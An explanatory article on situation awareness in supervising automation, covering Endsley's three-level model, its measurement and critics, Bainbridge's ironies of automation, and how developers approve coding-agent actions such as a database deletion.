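# Situation awareness under automation and what a person needs to know to approve an action

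## Monitoring, taking over and approving

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The concept belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It matters most where a machine does the routine work but a person is still responsible for the result. For example, an autopilot flies an aircraft while two pilots watch the instruments, and an automatic controller regulates a chemical plant's temperature while an operator monitors it from a control room. A more recent example is the AI agent, a system built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line. Agents write and run software while a developer does other work and answers occasional questions.

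Jobs of this sort existed before language models. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described how fifteen years of automation had created more and more jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. Bainbridge (1983), writing mainly about process plants, noted the irony that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial its human operator's contribution may be. The operator is the person who supervises an automated system while it works. In a process plant, normal running may be automatic while start-up and abnormal conditions stay manual, which leaves the operator with less to do than before, but with the harder part of the work.

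### Three jobs

An operator may have to monitor the system, take over when it fails, and approve or refuse particular actions before they happen. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) list these as separate activities and warn against treating a takeover button as proof that anyone has effective control.

Monitoring goes on for hours and has no deadline of its own. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, a study of air traffic control, Dekker and Woods (1999) start from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's description of an operator who observes displays, looks for signs of abnormal behaviour, makes small adjustments and decides when automatic control is no longer adequate. They find this too vague, because it assumes that the operator knows which deviations to look for and that the evidence will be clear. They distinguish an anomaly,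 where the process departs from what people expect, from an exception, where the anomaly is being handled badly or soon will be. A pump running hot is an anomaly, but if the automatic controller is already bringing the temperature down, there is no exception and the operator can leave the controller alone. The operator therefore has to know about both the pump and the controller, and effective supervisors look for this information before anyone reports it.

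When the operator has to take over, the process determines how much time there is. The operator needs the skill to do the work by hand, an understanding of the present state, and some idea of what the automation has been doing about the problem. Dekker and Woods retell a 1976 report on the Hoogovens steelworks, where supervisors could see little of the newly automated process. They did not know how their actions would interfere with the corrections the machine was already making, and they frequently left faults to escalate.

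Dekker and Woods ran an experiment on a proposed system in which pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only for exceptional situations. Four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher worked through an incident on a mock radar display. One aircraft had lost its radio and altitude reporting just after announcing a climb, and a rush of other traffic was approaching. One controller wanted to take all the incoming aircraft under direct control at once, but the others thought this would be a scramble. Having every pilot announce each manoeuvre would have flooded the controller with messages, and taking control of only the leading aircraft risked steering them into the ones behind. Eventually someone asked whether they had to do anything at all. Dekker and Woods call this a double bind, because a controller who steps in early has little evidence to justify restricting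 the traffic but would have little time left to act after waiting for more. The experiment used only six participants and static pictures of a hypothetical system, so it cannot show how often this would happen. But the participants failed to agree even without a hard time limit, which suggests that time pressure is not the only difficulty.

Approving happens at an approval point, a place in a process where the system stops and waits for a person's decision. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, build such points into the design of software around agents and call them human-in-the-loop checkpoints. Execution pauses there until a person gives permission, clarification or some other input. The approver, the person who decides whether the action goes ahead, needn't have been watching or be able to do the task by hand, but does need a correct idea of what this one action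 will do if it goes ahead now. Someone who has been monitoring may already have that idea, while someone just back from a meeting has to form it from whatever the system shows on the screen. The approver can take as long as they like to decide, although work stops in the meantime.

One person often does all three jobs within an afternoon, and care in one need not carry over to the next. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, the AI agents that write and run software. 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%); only 34% named a risky or destructive command. The survey also asked about seven types of action for which an agent may request permission, such as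 reading secret files or running destructive commands, and 64% of the developers often approved at least one type without close review. How closely developers read the code had little relation to how closely they looked at these actions. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference well within chance. These are volunteers' reports about themselves, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general, but the comparison is still informative because it covers two habits of the same people.

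### Levels of automation

The designer's division of the work between person and machine determines how much of each job falls to the person. A level of automation is one such division, specifying who monitors, who generates the options, who chooses and who acts. The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators. The table paraphrases the version that Dekker and Woods took from Sheridan's writings.

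| Level | What the machine does | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Follows it or not, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Says yes or no (**approval by consent**) |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time | Says no in time, or lets it happen (**approval by exception**) |
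| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it so decides | Learns what the machine passes on |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | None |

Only two of the ten levels of automation involve approval. At lower levels the machine advises and the person acts, and at higher levels the machine acts before the person hears of it. The two approval levels are adjacent but differ in what happens when the person doesn't respond. An approver who is asleep, busy or confused blocks the action under approval by consent but lets it through under approval by exception. Approval by exception therefore has to allow enough time for the person to notice the proposal, understand it and object.

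Requiring consent is the more cautious arrangement, but it does not protect against conflicts that the person fails to notice. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to clearances from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict, either because the clearance had incompatible goals or because the automated flight deck carried it out inappropriately. The pilots could disallow what the machine proposed, but they often failed to because they had not noticed the conflict, and time pressure made this worse. Conflicts in how the automation carried out the clearance were especially hard to detect, and pilots were most likely to miss one when the system did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would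 do next.

Approval by exception has a longer history as management by exception, which Dekker and Woods trace to writers on factory management. One of them, Frederick Taylor, recommended in 1911 that a manager see only condensed reports in which an assistant had already pointed out whatever was unusually good or bad. In the 1970s engineers replaced the assistant with a computer. Management by exception is broader than level 6, since it covers any arrangement in which a person steps in only when something is out of the ordinary. But in both forms of approval, somebody or something has to select what deserves the person's attention. If an alarm goes off when a measurement crosses a threshold, the designer has in effect decided when people will intervene, and Dekker and Woods argue that such thresholds typically prompt them too early or too late.

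A single scale also doesn't show which parts of the work are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each part to a different degree. A coding agent, for example, may be free to read any file but need the user's approval to change one. This puts the user at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, in control of the action. But the agent also gathered and analysed the information, so the user is judging its proposal on evidence the agent collected. Researchers have also explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep people involved in the work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) did this with a simulated control task.

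### User roles for AI agents

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) offer a shorter scale for agents, built around the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which the designer intends an agent to work without its user's involvement, and treat autonomy as a choice separate from capability. To illustrate this, they keep the agent and its tools the same at every level and request the same report on how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

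At level 1 the user is an *operator*, in a narrower sense than the one above. The operator plans the research and does most of it, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. A *collaborator* (level 2) edits a shared plan, splits the tasks with the agent and can take over the agent's part at any time. When the user is a *consultant* (level 3), the agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences. The user can pause the agent and request changes but may be unable to take direct control. The agent contacts an *approver* (level 4) only when it meets an obstacle it cannot clear alone, such as a login screen, a failure that stops the work or a consequential action that needs approval. It displays its plan but does not ask for comments. An *observer* (level 5) can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

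As the level rises, the user first loses the means to take over, then the occasion to approve, and is finally left with little besides monitoring. Users give approvals at level 1 as well as level 4, because a level 1 agent that proposes an action on its own initiative also waits for permission. But the level 1 operator, who planned the work and has been doing it all along, knows more when asked than a level 4 approver who may have seen nothing since making the request. Feng and colleagues recommend level 4 for work with many low-stakes decisions, and they list as open problems how to prevent rubber-stamping and how an agent can reliably identify which of its actions are consequential enough to ask about. They also observe that a level 4 agent's risk is similar to a level 5 agent's when a simple approval is the only safeguard against a dangerous result.

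The scheme is conceptual, with no experiment behind it, and is not always easy to apply. When Wu and colleagues tried the five roles as survey options, pilot participants found them hard and slow to interpret, so the final survey used a plain five-point scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting an organisation's own agents by risk, adopts all five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones.

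### Two errors and an example

An approver can go wrong by approving a harmful action or by refusing a good one, and either error is easy to avoid if the other is ignored. The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong proposals that the approver stops. If an agent makes a hundred requests and two are harmful, an approver who accepts them all is right ninety-eight times but has a catch rate of zero. Refusing them all would make the catch rate perfect, but the agent would get no work done.

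The harm from a wrong approval also often becomes apparent, whereas an approver who refuses an action may never find out whether it would have done any harm. Dekker and Woods noticed the same problem with early intervention in air traffic control, which removes the evidence of whether it was necessary. They suspected that controllers would drift back towards intervening late until the next close call frightened them.

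Suppose a developer has given a coding agent a long task and turned to other work. Two hours in, the agent asks permission to delete old rows from a database. The prompt shows the command and buttons to allow or refuse it. This is approval by consent, and the agent is right to ask at this point, since 65% of developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. The developer believes the agent is working on a test database, where old rows have no value, but it is connected to the live one, which holds real customers' records.

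The command on the screen is accurate and complete, but the user can read all of it and still not know what they are approving, because the prompt would be the same for the test database and the live one. Refusing the command on the test database would only delay the work, while approving it on the live database destroys data that people depend on.

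## Endsley's model of situation awareness

The developer in the database example reads the command correctly but is wrong about what it will do. Mica Endsley, an American human factors engineer, made this distinction part of what became the most widely used model of situation awareness. She defined the term in 1988 and presented the full theory in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995).

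Endsley defines situation awareness as perceiving the elements of one's surroundings within a limited area and period, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what state they will be in shortly afterwards. Endsley numbers these Levels 1, 2 and 3, which are unrelated to the levels of automation.

The job determines which elements matter. Endsley's slides for *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, list elements for pilots, including the aircraft's position and heading, the weather, the automation's settings and how far the aircraft can fly on its remaining fuel. A fighter pilot also needs to know which enemy aircraft can fire and how soon. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023), a guide for people who test military equipment, defines good awareness as having the information critical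 to the task and using it to look ahead, so a person doesn't have to know everything about a situation.

### The three levels

Suppose an air traffic controller is responsible for two aircraft whose routes cross. One is flying east, level at 33,000 feet. The other is flying north, climbing through 28,000 feet with permission to climb to 37,000. The controller has to keep them at least 1,000 feet apart vertically or five nautical miles apart horizontally. They are now more than fifty miles apart, so the display doesn't show a problem yet.

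At Level 1 the controller perceives the separate facts: two call signs, two positions, two altitudes and speeds, and a small arrow showing that the northbound aircraft is climbing. A controller who hasn't noticed the arrow is missing a Level 1 fact, however well they understand the rest.

Level 2 is the understanding that the northbound aircraft will climb through the other one's altitude near the place where their routes cross. To reach it, the controller has to combine several items on the display and see that they bear on the goal of keeping aircraft apart. The same facts would mean something different to someone with a different goal. A colleague planning the order of landings at an airport further north might care about the climb only because it affects the arrival time.

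Level 3 is the projection. The eastbound aircraft is 40 miles from the crossing and covers 8 miles a minute, while the northbound one is 35 miles away and covers 7. Both will get there in five minutes. In that time the northbound aircraft, climbing at 1,000 feet a minute, will gain 5,000 feet and reach 33,000. If nobody intervenes, the two will be at the same place and height at the same moment. An experienced controller would see that the pair needed watching without doing the arithmetic.

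The levels build on one another, but people don't always work through them in order. A controller who suspects a conflict will go back to the display to check an altitude, so a projection leads to a new perception. Acting on the projection also changes the situation. Once the controller has stopped an aircraft's climb, the old prediction is out of date and the controller has to look again.

### Attention, goals and mental models

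A controller with twenty aircraft on the display can't attend to all of them at once or keep all their details in mind. Endsley treats attention and working memory, which holds the few things a person has in mind at the moment, as the main limits on situation awareness. They most limit novices and people in unfamiliar situations.

Goals direct attention. A controller who is trying to keep aircraft apart looks at altitudes and crossing routes and ignores much else. A flashing label or an unexpected radio call can also capture the controller's attention and make them switch goals. Without this, they would miss anything irrelevant to their current goal. In Endsley's account, people constantly alternate between looking for what a goal requires and reacting to what stands out.

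Endsley's slides distinguish local awareness, which serves one goal, from global awareness, which a person needs to tell which goal should be active. Someone with local but not global awareness can be well informed about the wrong goal. Her example is the flight management system, the cockpit computer that guides an aircraft along a programmed route. Its display shows pilots a clear and accurate path, but it helps them less with relating that path to the landmarks around it or changing it quickly when plans change.

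The other aid is a mental model, a person's working understanding of how a system behaves. The controller knows that aircraft climb more slowly as the air gets thinner. They can combine this with one reading of the climb rate to work out that the northbound aircraft may be a little below 33,000 feet when it reaches the crossing, without watching the whole climb. The mental model also gives the controller a reason to check the altitude again in two minutes. Much of Level 2 and nearly all of Level 3 comes from such models, because a display of the present state doesn't show what will happen next.

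Experts have more of these models and can often recognise a situation as one of a familiar type, which is fast and takes little attention. But Green and colleagues note that experts can miss or misread information that contradicts what they expect, such as an aircraft whose type doesn't match the one on the paper strip that records the flight's details. A novice might have checked the type, because novices have to search for every item.

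Some information is lost before the person can attend to it. Pilots learn about the world by looking out of the window, talking to the crew and reading the aircraft's instruments, and Endsley's slides mark possible errors along each route. A sensor may not measure something important. The designer may have left a measurement off the display, or placed it where a busy pilot is unlikely to look. Heavy workload leaves less attention for each item, and stress tends to narrow attention to a few of them. Very light workload also causes trouble, because people who watch a quiet display for a long time become less alert.

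### Awareness, decisions and results

In Endsley's model, situation awareness is a state of knowledge, separate from the processes that produce it, such as perceiving and remembering, and from the decision that follows. Two controllers who both foresee a conflict between a northbound and an eastbound aircraft may still act differently, with one stopping the northbound aircraft's climb and the other turning the eastbound aircraft. Rules, training and preference influence that choice, and a controller with excellent awareness of the traffic can still choose badly.

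Good awareness can also precede a bad result even when the decision was reasonable. Suppose the controller foresees the conflict and has the northbound aircraft level off at 32,000 feet, 1,000 feet below the other. As they cross, turbulence lifts the northbound aircraft by 300 feet, and the controller has broken the separation rule despite having understood the situation. On another day, a colleague misses the same conflict, but the northbound pilot happens to ask to stay at 29,000 feet because of the wind higher up. The aircraft pass 4,000 feet apart, and the colleague finishes the shift with a perfect record.

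Green and colleagues describe the link between awareness and performance as probabilistic, meaning that good awareness makes good performance more likely but does not guarantee it. They therefore advise against inferring one from the other. This advice is especially important for people who supervise automation, because a machine that is working properly will produce good results regardless of what its operator knows.

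General knowledge is also distinct from situation awareness. A controller knows before starting work that aircraft need 1,000 feet of vertical separation, but the northbound aircraft's altitude has changed in the last minute. Only the altitude belongs to situation awareness, although the controller needs the rule to see why it matters. Some facts fall in between, such as an all-day runway closure, which the controller learns once and hardly has to keep in mind. In *Situation Awareness*, a commentary that strongly supports the concept, Wickens (2015) relates this boundary between long-term and working memory to how quickly the information changes.

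### Errors at each level

Investigators can use the levels to sort mistakes. Endsley's list of error types is used well beyond aviation. For example, *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* applies it to a hospital incident-reporting system. The examples in the table are invented and involve the two crossing aircraft.

| Level | Type of error | What it might look like |
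|---|---|---|
| 1 | The information was not available | The northbound aircraft's altitude reporting has failed |
| 1 | It was hard to see or make out | Two labels overlap on the display |
| 1 | The person did not look | The controller is busy with traffic elsewhere |
| 1 | The person misread it | The controller takes 28,000 feet for 23,000 |
| 1 | The person forgot it | The controller no longer remembers permitting the climb |
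| 2 | No mental model, or an incomplete one | A trainee doesn't know what the arrow means |
| 2 | The wrong mental model | The controller takes the aircraft for a different, slower type |
| 2 | Too much reliance on default values | The controller assumes it will level off at 29,000 feet, as this flight usually does |
| 3 | No mental model, or an incomplete one | The controller doesn't know how fast this type climbs |
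| 3 | Too much reliance on the current trend | The controller expects the climb rate to stay constant |

When information is missing at Level 1, people often fill the gap with a default assumption at Level 2. In the database example, the prompt doesn't include the database's name, so the developer makes the usual assumption that it is the test copy. If the name had been there in small print and the developer hadn't read it, the misunderstanding would have been the same, but its cause and remedy would have been different.

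Jones and Endsley (1996), in *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation*, sorted errors from incident reports that pilots and others had sent to a confidential NASA reporting system. They placed 76% of the errors at Level 1, about 20% at Level 2 and 3% at Level 3. Failures to look at or monitor available information made up 35% of all the errors, and missing information made up 13%. The remaining Level 1 errors involved information that was misread, forgotten or hard to detect.

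Most of these pilots went wrong before they had begun to interpret anything, and those in the largest group had the necessary reading in front of them. Adding another reading to the panel would help with the 13%, but it could make the 35% worse by giving pilots one more thing to monitor. People choose what to report, and they may find it easier to recall an instrument they overlooked than a prediction they never made, so errors of projection could be more common than the reported 3%.

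### Measuring awareness

Good results don't prove good awareness, so researchers need another way to find out what a person knows. Endsley's method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). While a participant works in a simulator, the experimenter freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks questions about the situation before resuming. The simulator records the true state at the moment of the freeze, so the experimenter can mark each answer right or wrong, usually with some margin for near misses.

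The questions have to suit the job, so researchers develop them through goal-directed task analysis, which Green and colleagues describe as a series of structured interviews with people who know the work. The researchers list the person's goals, then the decisions each goal requires, then what the person must perceive, understand and predict to make those decisions. The analysis takes considerable time, and the questions will not transfer to a different role or system.

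Suppose an experimenter freezes the simulation when the northbound aircraft passes 28,000 feet. The experimenter accepts altitudes within 1,000 feet of the true value.

| Question | Level | Controller's answer | True state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How high is the eastbound aircraft? | 1 | 33,000 feet | 33,000 feet | 1 |
| How high is the northbound aircraft? | 1 | 28,500 feet | 28,000 feet | 1 |
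| Which of the two is climbing? | 1 | The northbound one | The northbound one | 1 |
| Does either have permission to climb through the other's altitude? | 2 | No | Yes, the northbound one | 0 |
| Will they come too close in the next five minutes if nobody intervenes? | 3 | No | Yes | 0 |

The controller answered three of the five questions correctly, but the overall score of 60% is less useful than the breakdown, which is 100% at Level 1 and zero at Levels 2 and 3. The controller has seen everything but has not realised that the aircraft are on course to meet.

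Experimenters repeat the freeze several times and compare conditions, since anyone can make a single mistake. Suppose twenty controllers each went through three freezes with an old display and three with a new one, and 33 of the 60 answers to the last question were right with the old display and 48 of 60 with the new one. The share of correct predictions would have risen from 55% to 80%, whether or not any simulated aircraft had come too close. Green and colleagues cite a 1988 comparison by Endsley of an old and a new set of aircraft electronics. The objective awareness test showed that an upgraded targeting system made operators better at finding enemy aircraft.

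SAGAT is mostly limited to simulators because nobody can freeze a real flight. Because the screens are blank during the questions, it also measures memory, and a controller may have no reason to memorise an altitude that is always on the display. The Situation Present Assessment Method instead leaves the displays on and times the answers, on the reasoning that an aware person either knows the answer or knows at once where to look.

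In Gilson, Garland and Koonce's *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (1994), Lloyd Hitchcock, a specialist in air traffic control, raised another doubt, about the "true state". He objected that scoring people against the experimenter's picture of a situation assumes that the experimenter chose the right things to measure and that each measurement has one correct value. Even an altitude can mean height above the ground or above sea level. Task analysis partly answers this objection because it bases the questions on what practitioners say they need. But a participant still gets no credit for tracking something useful that nobody thought to ask about.

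It would be much easier to ask people how aware they were. The best-known questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), has people rate their understanding of the situation, the demand it made on their attention, and the supply of attention they had available. The score is

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

On scales from 1 to 7, the controller above might rate understanding at 6, demand at 3 and supply at 5. The result is 6 − (3 − 5) = 8, towards the top of a range from −5 to 13. The calculation uses no information about the aircraft. People can't report a conflict they haven't noticed, so the controller could sincerely give ratings that produce a high score five minutes before a collision.

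Green and colleagues report that, across multiple studies, SART predicts mission performance significantly but only weakly. They still see value in self-ratings, which capture how people perceive their own awareness and work for almost any job with little preparation. That perception matters in practice because someone who feels well informed may see no reason to check. Ratings by an expert observer don't rely on the operator's memory, but the observer sees only behaviour and has to guess at the understanding behind it.

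### The charge of circularity

After an accident, investigators often conclude that somebody "lost situation awareness". In *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution*, Flach (1995) warned against treating situation awareness as a cause. He thought the concept was useful as a description because it drew attention to how closely people and their surroundings interact, but that as an explanation it was a "simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer" that would eventually obstruct research.

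If the two aircraft collided, investigators might conclude that the controller had lost awareness of the northbound one. If their only evidence was that the controller let it climb into the other's path, that conclusion would restate the error without explaining it. A finding that the two labels had overlapped for forty seconds while the controller was on the telephone would be more informative, because investigators could check it against recordings and a designer could try to prevent the overlap.

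Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, made a broader criticism of such concepts. They called them folk models, meaning everyday notions that pass for scientific explanations. Their main example was complacency, which is checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate warrants, but they criticized situation awareness on the same grounds. They argued that researchers replace one large label with another instead of breaking it down into specific things they can measure, such as perception or memory. They also argued that no observation could prove the resulting claim false, because any error would count as evidence for it, and that people then apply the label to situations it was never meant to cover.

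An explanation can also be circular when it uses two labels. Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, repeats an exchange he credits to Flach, in which an operator is said to have lost awareness because of complacency, and the proof of complacency is the loss of awareness. For Dekker, "loss of situation awareness" names the difference between what an operator knew then and what an investigator knows now. This difference always exists, because someone who knows how events ended can find a fact that would have helped.

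Dekker is partly concerned with blame. He reports that 85% of the Australian air safety investigator's reports in 1996 referred to a loss of situation awareness, and that a prosecutor used the phrase to argue that an operator had been criminally negligent in an accident that killed two people. He also imagines a lawyer questioning a doctor whose patient has died. The doctor agrees that good care requires accurate situation awareness, then admits not having known that the same combination of drugs had caused this patient problems eighteen years earlier in another state. The lawyer ends the questioning there, without asking how the doctor could have found out.

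Endsley's slides list problems with situation awareness as a major causal factor in 88% of the 1989 to 1992 airline accidents she reviewed that were associated with human error. This figure shows that pilots often had a wrong or incomplete picture, but not why. Hitchcock pointed out that the word "loss" in "loss of situation awareness" can also mislead, because people in such accidents seldom have no idea of their surroundings. He thought far more problems came from a faulty picture than from having none.

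Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the critics in 2008. They pointed to a large body of experiments on situation awareness, mental workload and trust, and argued that researchers could measure all three through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports. They also argued that situation awareness was distinct from performance, attention, memory and decision-making, and that claims about it were falsifiable. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley reviewed the criticisms of her model and attributed them to misreadings.

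The reply succeeds for experiments. When a researcher scores a controller's answers before any conflict has developed, the score doesn't depend on how the episode ends. A prediction can then turn out to be wrong. A new display might raise awareness scores without changing performance, or improve performance even though people understood less. Endsley and Kiris, for example, found poorer comprehension under full automation by questioning people directly rather than inferring it from an accident. Scoring each level separately also largely meets Dekker and Hollnagel's demand for specific, measurable parts.

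It works less well for accident reports, because nobody could pause the flight to ask the crew what they knew. Investigators can still find evidence that doesn't depend on the outcome. A voice recording may include a pilot saying where the aircraft is, and a data recorder can show what the instruments displayed at the time. If the pilot names the wrong location two minutes before the crash, investigators don't have to infer the mistaken belief from the crash itself. Flach's objection still applies when there is no such evidence.

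Even a sound measurement does not answer part of his argument. A low score at Level 2 shows that the person's understanding is poor but not why, and the cause may be a cluttered display, poor training or too many aircraft. A researcher can find the cause in an experiment by changing one thing, such as the display, and measuring the effect on awareness and performance. If both improve, better awareness plausibly helped, though the display might also have improved performance by some other route. Flach had recommended much the same programme in 1995, when he wrote that the concept, as a description, could lead to research into how the design of systems affects their results.

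### Awareness in the whole system

Dekker objects to the concept itself as well as to careless accident reports. He thinks it treats the mind as an imperfect mirror of a separate world, so any error in the mirror appears to be the person's fault. Flach (2015), in *Situation Awareness: Context Matters!*, similarly describes the dispute as a choice between treating mind and world as two systems and treating them as one.

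Neville Stanton, a British human factors researcher, and his colleagues developed an alternative to Endsley's model called distributed situation awareness, in which awareness belongs to the whole system of people and devices. In air traffic control, for example, the controller knows about a conflict between two aircraft, a paper strip records the permitted altitude, the radar computer has the climb rate, and a colleague in the next room knows that a third aircraft is on its way. Each person needs only the information their own task requires, and the system works when that information reaches them at the right time. One part of the system can also make up for a weakness in another, as when an automatic alert warns of a conflict the controller has missed.

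Edwin Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995) describes how airline crews prepare to land. They use a card to look up the correct speeds for the aircraft's weight, then slide small markers around the rim of the airspeed dial to match. The pilot can then compare the needle with the markers instead of remembering the numbers. If a SAGAT question asked for those speeds while the instruments were blanked, a pilot who was flying well might answer incorrectly.

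Supporters of this view accept much of what Dekker says but keep the concept of situation awareness. *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015), a reply to him, argues that he has tacitly adopted an approach that looks for a broken component, and that this inevitably leads him to doubt the whole concept. According to its subtitle, systems, not people, lose situation awareness. An investigator who takes this view would ask how information moved, or failed to move, between the controller, the strip, the computer and the neighbouring room, and would have less reason to end the inquiry at the last person who touched the controls.

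To study a distributed system, Stanton's group breaks down transcripts and observations into a network of linked pieces of information and marks which people and devices used each one. This shows who depended on whom, but it doesn't by itself establish that anyone's understanding was correct, which is what SAGAT scores. Calling a paper strip aware is also misleading, because it can hold an altitude without understanding anything. It might be clearer to say that information is distributed across the system, while comprehension and projection mostly remain with people or with software that makes predictions.

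The two approaches are compatible in practice, and an approval needs both. In the database example, the agent's configuration file contains the address of the live database, so the decisive fact is present in the system as a whole. An analyst following Stanton would trace why that address never reached the prompt, while one following Endsley would ask the developer, before they approved the command, which database it would change.

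## How automating routine work erodes awareness

In the two hours before the agent asked to delete the rows, the developer in the database example did none of the work that would have shown which database the agent was using. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge described a similar loss of awareness among process operators. Her paper contains no experiment, but its argument is still the usual starting point. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi extend it to people who supervise AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

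### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who think of operators as slow and unreliable try to automate as much of the operators' work as possible. They automate the easy tasks first, which leaves the operator with the harder ones, whether or not these suit people. When an operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong and the process may need unusual treatment. Bainbridge concluded that the operator should then be more skilled and less busy than someone who runs the process by hand every day.

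Automation tends to make operators less skilled. A practised operator controls a chemical process with a few well-timed adjustments, but one who is out of practice makes a change, waits to see its effect and corrects it too late, so the temperature or pressure starts to swing. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process responds largely by acting on it. The first operators of automated plants had often spent years running plants by hand. Bainbridge warned that the new systems relied on their skills, which later generations would have little chance to acquire.

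The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing recently. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who takes over in an emergency has to act before finding this out.

Monitoring is an unreliable way to supply the missing context. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems instead, but someone then has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write down the readings to keep them attentive, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

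Bainbridge also saw a problem in asking people to check a machine's decisions. A computer may weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, so the operator can't repeat the calculation and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If a company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, it is unclear why human judgement should decide which of its answers to accept. She called the monitor's task impossible, which is too strong for many approvals because checking one decisive fact can be much easier than redoing the work. The developer couldn't have repeated two hours of coding in a minute, but could have looked up the name of the database. Her objection is hardest to answer when no such fact exists or the approver doesn't know which one to look for.

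### The out-of-the-loop problem

The out-of-the-loop problem is that people perform more slowly and less well when they must take over a task that automation has been doing. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) write that the operator is slow to notice an automation failure, may then not know what to do about it, and may have forgotten how to do the task by hand. In slides for her company, SA Technologies, Endsley adds that an operator must track the automation as well as the system it controls. For example, a pilot may know the aircraft's altitude but not the autopilot's mode.

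In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris attributed the problem to a loss of skill and situation awareness, and gave three reasons why awareness might suffer.

Automating routine work erodes awareness partly because people stop noticing things. Their vigilance fades when a display is quiet, even if they are trying to keep watch. A complacent operator may be alert but looking at something else because the machine has always been right so far. Kaber and Endsley associate complacency with highly reliable automation, which gives people good reason to be confident. They also point out that automation can leave the person monitoring it with less manual work but too many components to watch.

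Automating routine work also erodes awareness because people process information passively. An operator who controls a plant has to predict what each adjustment will do and soon finds out whether the prediction was right, while one who watches a computer make the same adjustment can see the same readings without predicting anything. Memory research gives some reason to expect a difference. In *The Generation Effect* (1978), Slamecka and Graf found that people remembered words better when they had produced them from a cue than when they had only read them. Kaber and Endsley use the term "passive information processor" for someone who observes another controller's actions and agrees or disagrees with them. An approver who has been away until the prompt appears is in much the same position.

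The third reason is that automation changes the feedback people receive. When the F-16 fighter replaced mechanical controls with electronic ones, pilots at first had trouble judging their airspeed because the stick no longer vibrated. Engineers had to make the stick vibrate artificially, even though the airspeed was still on the instrument panel. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by correcting for it, which Bainbridge called camouflage. The readings then stay normal until the controller can no longer compensate.

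Software that gives advice can remove a different kind of feedback. *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft* (Endsley and Kiris, 1993) discusses expert systems, which are programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. A pilot who reads a sensor directly knows which sensor it is and how far to trust it. An expert system merges the readings before it recommends anything, so the pilot may know less about how far to trust the recommendation. Endsley and Kiris warned that removing the pilot from the decision could also discard information the pilot would need later in the flight.

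The developer lost feedback in the same way. Anyone who connects to a database by hand normally has to specify which one, and many tools then display its name. The agent made the connection, so the developer never took the step that would have exposed the mistake.

### The navigation experiment

These three mechanisms usually occur together, so investigators can't tell from an accident how much each contributed. Endsley and Kiris were largely able to separate them in a 1995 experiment in which participants chose routes for a car, with or without the help of an expert system.

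In one problem from their 1993 study, a driver is late, can afford four gallons of petrol and has three possible routes.

| Petrol needed | Journey time | Probability the system gives |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 gallons | 2 hours 10 minutes | 25% |
| 3.2 gallons | 2 hours 30 minutes | 63% |
| 3.0 gallons | 3 hours 5 minutes | 12% |

A driver who compares the routes rejects the fastest because it needs slightly too much petrol, then takes the next fastest, the middle route. A driver who sees 63% beside that route can accept it without comparing anything. If petrol turns out to be cheaper than expected and they can now afford five gallons, the first driver knows immediately that the fastest route is possible again, but the second has to start from the beginning, even though all the figures were on the screen.

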